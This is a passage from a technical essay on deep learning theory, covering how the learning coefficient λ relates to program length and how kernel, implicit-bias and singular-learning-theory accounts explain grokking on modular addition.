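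Hoogland suggested comparing λ with its highest value in the same model class. λ depends on the choice of model class, much as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function, depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language. Changing the language alters all the lengths by at most a constant. Hoogland offered what he called a "wild conjecture" that the learning coefficients of different model classes are similarly related.

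Relative coefficients may well be the right tool for comparing two solutions within one network, but they don't help compare architectures. For both the full matrix and the convolution, λ doesn't vary with the target, so their relative coefficients are always 1, yet their errors differ by a factor of 85 when the true map is a convolution (own calculation). Dividing λ by its maximum removes the difference between architectures that we want to explain. Skalse made a related objection, that fully connected and convolutional networks generalize noticeably differently because their parameter-function maps differ.

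A more direct argument starts from the size of the network that generates the data. If a network with three hidden neurons produces the labels and a network with four learns them, the spare neuron makes the solution more degenerate. Nagayasu and Watanabe's upper bounds make this precise, including for convolutional networks. Skalse replied that this amounts to assuming that the network's inductive bias matches the world. I agree that the argument needs such an assumption, but it is a specific one, that a small network of the same kind can describe the data. For photographs, the evidence for this assumption comes from work on local and hierarchical structure, not from the learning coefficient λ.

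### From λ to program length

If the learning coefficient λ measured program length, a low λ would mean that the true function has a short program, whatever the architecture. Several results connect λ to program length, but none shows that they are the same.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* proves that a sender can transmit n examples using about λ log n − (m − 1) log log n nats more than the shortest possible code for the true distribution. The sender transmits approximate weights, then the data encoded with the resulting model. Weight settings that fill more volume get shorter codes. For the exact 16-input convolution at 1,000 examples, the leading term, λ log n, is 884 nats with the full matrix and 10 with the convolution (own calculation).

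These lengths leave out the architecture, which the sender and receiver already share. The omission hardly matters here, because a program needs only a short loop to apply three weights at every position. The full matrix has no loop, so the sender must specify every copy of each weight and all the zeros. The convolution has a short program in any ordinary programming language, but its λ is low only in an architecture that can reuse weights.

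The experiments in that paper used Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels until the loss rose by 0.5. Over a large part of training, the number of levels needed rose linearly with the estimated LLC, with an R² of at least 0.98. Their approximate theory predicts that the logarithm of the number of levels is linear in the learning coefficient λ, so a linear fit to the number itself can agree with the theory only over a limited range. The fit is good evidence that LLC estimates track how much precision the weights need. Since the Pythia models share one design, we can infer little from it about differences between architectures.

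Treating the program itself as the parameter gives a closer link to programs. Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021), in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, take the discrete codes that a universal Turing machine runs and extend them to a continuous space in which each symbol can be uncertain. They also sketch how λ relates to a program's length. Symbols that the computation never uses can vary freely and add nothing to λ, so a shorter program, which leaves more symbols unused, has a lower upper bound on λ. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) develops this approach with codes that specify which errors can occur and how probable they are. The expected loss is then an analytic function of the code, as Watanabe's theory requires.

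Murfet's note *Simple versus Short* shows that λ and program length can still differ. Suppose the machine misreads a symbol with a small probability ε. If one misreading spoils the output, the loss grows as ε² and the symbol adds ½ to λ. If the program can recover from one misreading but not two, the loss grows as ε⁴ and the symbol adds only ¼. A program can recover from a single misreading by running three times and taking a majority vote.

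A longer program can therefore have a lower λ than a shorter one. For example, a program with 100 symbols, each with one possible misreading that spoils the output, has a λ of 50. Running it three times and taking a vote reduces the contribution of these symbols to at most 25. If the voting instructions add fewer than 50 symbols, each contributing at most ½ to λ, the longer program has the lower λ (own calculation). Murfet says it isn't known whether neural network training favors this kind of error correction.

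Bushnaq's 2025 derivation, *From SLT to AIT*, works with neural networks directly. It concerns a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior over a bounded set of weights and binary labels. For any weight setting w* and any tolerance ε, the learner's total expected log loss on n examples, in bits, is at most

(total expected loss of w*) + nε + C(w*, ε).

C is the number of bits needed to pick out the weights whose log-probabilities stay within ε of those of w* on every possible input. It equals the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the total prior volume to the volume of those weights. The proof keeps only these weights in the average over the prior, which can only make the learner look worse.

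The bound holds at every sample size, and the examples need not come from a single distribution, so it also covers a classifier trained on outdoor photographs and tested indoors. However, C requires agreement on all inputs, whereas λ concerns the average loss on the training distribution. Bushnaq suggests that C may grow in proportion to log(1/ε), with a coefficient usually larger than λ, but leaves this open.

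C depends on the architecture in the same way as λ. Suppose that in the repaired polynomial u ranges from −2 to 2, x ranges from −1 to 1, and the function's value must be accurate to within 0.01. Specifying x⁴ then takes 3.2 bits, while specifying 0 takes 9.2 bits (own calculation). A shorter program exists for 0, but this learner's prior doesn't reflect it.

To connect C with program length, Bushnaq needs neural networks and a universal Turing machine with limited time and memory to simulate each other with little overhead. He thinks something like this is true in one direction, because a computer with enough resources can simulate any network. The other direction is probably false for many architectures, including polynomials, which count as networks under his definition. It might hold for transformers that write out intermediate steps, since these can simulate such a machine. He hasn't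 managed to prove it, because weights not needed to store the program can still interfere with the computation and so can't vary completely freely.

Even a proof of both directions would leave much of the architecture question open. It would show that replacing one architecture with another adds at most a constant number of bits to the bound on the total error, however many examples there are. But a constant of 50,000 bits would allow a difference of one bit per image on a training set the size of CIFAR-10's, which equals the loss from guessing a two-class label with a fair coin (own calculation). We would still have to calculate the constant to explain Inception's lead.

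## Modular addition as a common test

Modular addition is one of the few tasks for which all these theories yield definite claims. The network receives two numbers, a and b, between 0 and p − 1, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. For p = 53, the answer to 50 + 10 is 7. There are p² = 2,809 possible pairs. A typical experiment trains on a random 40% of them (1,123 pairs) and tests on the rest. Each number is encoded as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the encoding doesn't indicate that 7 comes after 6.

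In 2022, Power and colleagues discovered that small transformers trained on such tables can fit the training pairs quickly, do badly on the other pairs for a long time, and then reach near-perfect test accuracy, a pattern known as grokking. A theory has to explain why the first solution fails on new pairs, why the later one works, and why training takes so long to get from one to the other.

### Why a fixed kernel only memorizes the table

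In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) studied a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. Each neuron computes (u_a + v_b)², where u_a and v_b are its weights for the two numbers a and b, and adds w_c times the result to the score of answer c. At the start of training, the network behaves approximately like kernel regression.

Their lower bound applies to kernel methods that are permutation-equivariant, meaning that renaming the numbers in the data only renames the predictions. The first number, the second number and the answer can each be renamed differently. For some constant C, any such method trained on fewer than Cp² pairs has an expected squared error at least half that of always predicting zero. To do better, the method therefore needs a constant fraction of the table, however large p is.

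As with rotations of the input, an equivariant method necessarily learns every renamed version of the addition table equally well. With few examples, a fixed kernel combines too few functions to approximate most of these tables.

For p = 53, we can calculate the size of the effect when all the answers use the same kernel. The functions of a pair (a, b) form a space with 2,809 dimensions: one for the constant, 52 for functions of a alone, 52 for functions of b alone, and 2,704 for interactions. An equivariant kernel gives all the interactions the same eigenvalue, and the addition table is made up only of interactions, apart from a constant. The kernel can therefore recover at most 1,123/2,704, or 42%, of the table's power on average from 1,123 examples. Those examples make up 40% of the table, so if the kernel fits them exactly, its squared error on the unseen pairs is at least 97% of the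 error of a constant prediction (own calculation).

Mohamadi and colleagues also proved that the initial kernel of a moderately wide network can fit any consistent set of training labels. Together, the two results explain the first stage of grokking. The limit they proved applies to squared error, and a prediction with a large squared error can still give the right answer the highest score. They conjecture that a similar limit holds for accuracy.

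### What small weights make possible

Networks that fit the training data with small weights need fewer examples. In one version of the task, the network takes a triple (a, b, c) and predicts whether c is the right answer. About p² of the p³ triples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for a low squared error, while equivariant kernels need on the order of p³. In the usual version, where the network predicts one of p answers, about p^(5/3) of the p² pairs (a, b) are enough for a low error rate.

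To prove this, Mohamadi and colleagues built a perfect solution by hand out of Fourier waves, with no weight larger than 1. They also showed that networks with small weights are too limited to fit many examples by accident. They measured size by the largest weight because Adam is thought to keep that weight small, but their experiments used gradient descent with a tiny penalty on the largest weight.

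For p = 53, p^(5/3) is about 750 pairs, or 27% of the table. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, not a usable guarantee. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the error rate is the square root of p^(5/3)/n, where n is the number of training pairs. Guaranteeing an error below 10% would therefore take more pairs than the table contains unless p is above a million (own calculation).

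Training the full network is also permutation-equivariant, so the symmetry alone doesn't explain why the kernel fails. For p = 53 there are about 2⁶⁷⁷ renamed addition tables, and each answer carries at most 5.7 bits, so an equivariant learner needs at least about 118 pairs to identify the right table (own calculation). A fixed kernel trained on 1,123 pairs still does almost nothing on unseen pairs, which leaves a lot of room for a learner that can change its features to do better.

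### Fourier features from the maximum margin

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues took apart a transformer that had learned modular addition and found that it represented numbers as rotations around a circle. For a frequency k, the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

is highest when c is the right answer. A squaring neuron can help compute this score because (u_a + v_b)² contains the product 2u_a v_b, and the product of a wave in a and a wave in b contains a wave in a + b.

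Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, showed that the margin theory predicts this solution. Their result applies to squaring networks with at least 4(p − 1) hidden neurons and the whole table as training data. In every such network with the largest possible margin, each neuron's weights u, v and w are cosine waves of the same frequency, and the network uses all (p − 1)/2 frequencies. The margin is measured relative to a norm suited to this architecture, the cube root of the sum of the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors.

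A neuron's average margin is proportional to a sum over frequencies, where each term is the product of the Fourier coefficients of u, v and w. If a neuron of fixed size splits its weights equally between two frequencies, this sum falls by 29%, so one frequency per neuron is best. Using many frequencies across the network helps by widening the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones. With p = 53 and one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score 0.993. With all 26 frequencies summed, the right answer scores 26 and every wrong answer scores −0.5 (own calculation).

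When Morwani and colleagues trained such networks with a small penalty on the same norm, the margin approached the theoretical maximum and almost every neuron had a single frequency. In ReLU networks with an ordinary weight penalty, a typical neuron had about 90% of its power in one frequency. Some other solutions fit the whole table without this structure, but they have smaller margins.

The theorem predicts what a network learns in unusual detail, but it assumes that the network has seen the entire table, so it doesn't cover unseen pairs. It also doesn't describe the order in which features appear. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) does so for a squaring network, describing training as a series of plateaus in which the network learns one Fourier feature at a time.

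### Grokking as a late exit from the lazy regime

Together, the kernel and margin results suggest why generalization is delayed. The network first fits the training pairs with almost fixed features, which doesn't help with unseen pairs. A weight penalty or the implicit bias of gradient descent then slowly changes those features until the network reaches a solution that generalizes. Mohamadi and colleagues credit Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024) with a framework in which this change from an early to a late bias provably causes grokking. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) likewise analyses a fast phase that approaches the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift towards the rich solution.

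In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) tested the idea by multiplying the network's output by a constant. A large constant makes training lazier, because small weight changes are then enough to fit the labels. On modular arithmetic, a large constant lengthened the delay and a small one removed it. The same adjustment removed grokking in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied.

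They also found a counterexample to an earlier explanation, that grokking happens because weight decay shrinks the weights. A two-layer network trained without weight decay still grokked, even though its weights grew during training. They argue that large starting weights cause grokking by making training lazy, and that other ways of making training lazy have the same effect.

According to Kumar and colleagues, grokking requires three conditions. The initial kernel must be poorly suited to the task, training must start in the lazy regime, and the training set must be large enough for the network to generalize eventually but not so large that it generalizes immediately. For modular addition, the kernel lower bound implies the first condition.

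Mohamadi and colleagues measured the kernel during training and found that it changed very little until the network had fitted the training pairs, then changed drastically. This happened in both the squaring network and a one-layer transformer. Starting from smaller weights closed the gap between training and test accuracy, but the network took longer to generalize. Grokking can therefore disappear because the network fits the training data more slowly, not because it generalizes earlier.

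The experiments support the lazy-to-rich account well, but they don't give a formula for the length of the delay. The effective learning rate, roughly the step size relative to the size of the weights, also matters. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) trained a transformer with one attention block on addition modulo 117, and raising this rate could trigger grokking at any point in training.

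### Learning coefficients for the two solutions

Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move between two solutions with similar training loss, from a memorizing one with a high λ to a generalizing one with a low λ. They derived formulas for both λ values in the squaring network with K hidden neurons.

For the memorizing solution, they freeze the hidden weights at their random starting values and train only the pK output weights. The model is then linear in its weights, so λ is half the number of independent directions, as in any linearized network. They give a range for this number.

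For the generalizing solution, all the weights can change. Each neuron has 3p weights, but multiplying its hidden weights by α and its output weights by 1/α² leaves the function unchanged, so only 3p − 1 directions per neuron change it. If the neurons are in general position, each of these directions adds ½ to λ. If the solution has only K_eff distinct neurons, Cullen and colleagues replace K by K_eff. The table gives the values for p = 53 and K = 1,024 (own calculation).

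| Solution | Formula for λ | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing, hidden weights frozen | between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK | 2,782.5 to 27,136 |
| Generalizing, all neurons distinct | ½K(3p − 1) | 80,896 |
| Generalizing, 208 distinct neurons | ½ × 208 × (3p − 1) | 16,432 |

The memorizing solution's λ is at the top of its range. The squared features can produce any function on the addition table, so 1,024 random features are linearly independent and λ is 27,136 (own calculation).

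At equal width, the basic formulas rank the solutions in the wrong order, giving the generalizing solution a λ about three times as high. The comparison is unfair, because one formula counts only the output weights and the other counts all the weights. The generalizing solution has the lower λ if it uses at most 343 distinct neurons. A maximum-margin network needs no more than 4(p − 1) = 208, which gives the last row of the table. But that row's λ assumes that the other 816 neurons contribute nothing. Each unused neuron can raise λ by as much as p/2, so the total could be as high as 38,056 (own calculation). The formulas therefore don't establish the ranking that the explanation depends on.

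The value of 80,896 is also too high for this task. The whole table has only 53³ = 148,877 output values, so the loss can curve in at most that many directions, which would make λ about 74,400 for a solution in general position. The formula counts some weight changes that would matter for general inputs but have no effect on these pairs, and this becomes a problem at widths above about 942. At 1,123 examples, λ/n would be 72 nats, compared with an excess loss of 0.49 for a constant prediction with noise variance 1 (own calculation), so the prediction law is far outside its range here.

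### What the measurements show

Cullen and colleagues' measurements support the formula's general shape. The estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) of the final network rose linearly with p at a fixed width and with width at a fixed p. Networks of every width generalized, so they concluded that a wide network isn't simply a small solution plus redundant neurons. With their sampler settings, directions with curvature well below about 0.17 contribute little to the estimate (own calculation), so the growth with width may partly reflect the number of strongly curved directions in each network.

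In an earlier experiment, *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) also found estimates that rose linearly with p, at about 8p where their theory gave a minimum of 4p. But their result for width was different, with estimates rising more slowly than the number of parameters. For p = 53, different runs learned between four and seven circular representations, and the estimates stayed within about 10% of one another.

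They also trained the same architecture on random commutative tables, whose only pattern is the symmetry between a and b. The estimates grew roughly as p², and up to p = 25 they almost equalled the number of training examples, apart from a constant offset. At p = 25 the estimate is about 500 for the random table and 200 for addition (own calculation from the reported slopes). This is better evidence than the formulas provide that a memorizing solution is more complex than a generalizing one. Still, the experiment compares solutions to two different tasks, whereas grokking involves two solutions to the same task.

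Cullen and colleagues studied grokking more directly by tracking the LLC during training, averaged over 100 runs with p = 53 and 1,024 hidden neurons. The estimate peaked while the network was memorizing, then fell as test accuracy climbed, even though it was calculated from the training data alone. Higher learning rates gave lower peaks and a shorter delay between memorization and generalization.

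The average curvature of the loss, measured by the trace of the Hessian, followed nearly the same path as the LLC through the transition. The two separated only after test accuracy levelled off, when the LLC kept falling and the curvature began to rise. So the LLC was little more useful than curvature for detecting grokking in this experiment. Estimates made during training also have the problem Cai identified, since the weights may not be near a minimum. A reader of the post on modular addition objected that its LLC curve didn't show where generalization began, and that falling training loss might explain the change.

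### Ranking the solutions does not give the timing

The number of training examples is constant throughout a run, so the posterior's relative weighting of the solutions doesn't change while the network groks. Cullen and colleagues therefore use λ only to rank the solutions, not to predict when the network moves between them. They call their explanation of the learning-rate effect interpretive because they did not derive it from SGD's dynamics.

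In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada hypothesized, by analogy with chemistry, that the time between memorizing and generalizing depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Of 500 networks trained with p = 53, 168 grokked. The relation had the expected direction but explained little of the variation. In chemistry, a reaction's speed depends on the height of the barrier between two states, which can't be calculated from the difference between their energies alone. Lakkapragada names estimating such barriers as the next step.

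The same paper reports in a footnote that a wide ReLU network that memorized a sine-wave regression task had a lower LLC than a linear model that used Fourier features and generalized. This is a reason not to use the LLC to judge which of two architectures has generalized.

Physicists identify a phase transition by how it sharpens as the system grows, so a steep curve from a single run isn't enough to show that grokking is one. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) applied this kind of test to modular addition, and its results strongly favour a transition over a smooth change. They don't establish which type of transition it is, so they don't confirm the free-energy account in particular.

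### Embeddings, attention and shared weights

The squaring network has separate weights for the first and second number, but many transformers use the same embedding, a learned vector for each number, in both positions. Mohamadi and colleagues say their result that training is permutation-equivariant extends to such transformers with small modifications. Sharing the embedding reduces the number of possible renamings, because both inputs must be renamed in the same way. By the earlier counting argument, the minimum number of pairs falls from about 118 to 79 (own calculation).

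If the network also combines the two embeddings symmetrically, for example by adding them, it must give the same answer for (a, b) and (b, a). With 40% of the table in the training set, about 39% of the test pairs are mirror images of training pairs (own calculation), and a network that has only memorized its training data would get all of these right. Test accuracy well above chance therefore doesn't always mean that a network has learned to add. Experiments with different embeddings also aren't directly comparable unless they keep mirrored pairs on the same side of the train-test split.

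Attention affects the details of the learned algorithm. Researchers distinguish a "clock" algorithm, which adds angles on a circle, from a less intuitive "pizza" algorithm, and small changes to a network's settings can determine which one it learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, and that fully connected networks and transformers both use it. If so, architecture has less effect on the kind of solution a network finds than on how quickly it finds it and how many training pairs it needs. The work described here doesn't include a controlled comparison of that number across architectures.

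The number of frequencies seems to vary. Panickssery and Vaintrob's networks used four to seven of the 26 frequencies available at p = 53, while the maximum-margin theorem implies that a squaring network at the maximum margin uses all 26. The theorem doesn't cover Panickssery and Vaintrob's architecture, and their networks may also have been far from the maximum margin.

### The four accounts side by side

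All these explanations came after the discovery of grokking, so "predicted" in the table means that theorists can derive the result from the task and the architecture without training a network.

| Theory | Predicted | Described afterwards | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel theory | A fixed equivariant kernel can fit the training pairs, but needs a constant fraction of the table for low squared error | The kernel changes little until the network has fitted its training pairs, then changes greatly | Whether the same limit holds for accuracy; which features the network learns later |
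| Implicit bias | Maximum-margin squaring networks use one frequency per neuron and all frequencies overall; small-weight solutions need about p^(5/3) pairs | Smaller outputs or starting weights remove the delay | How long the delay lasts; why some networks use only a few frequencies |
| Singular learning theory | λ grows linearly with p and width for generalizing solutions in general position | The LLC peaks during memorization and falls as test accuracy rises | Whether the generalizing solution has the lower λ at equal width; when training reaches it |
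| Architecture-based accounts | Training is equivariant to renaming; symmetric shared embeddings give the answers to mirrored pairs | Fully connected networks and transformers learn closely related algorithms | How many pairs each architecture needs |
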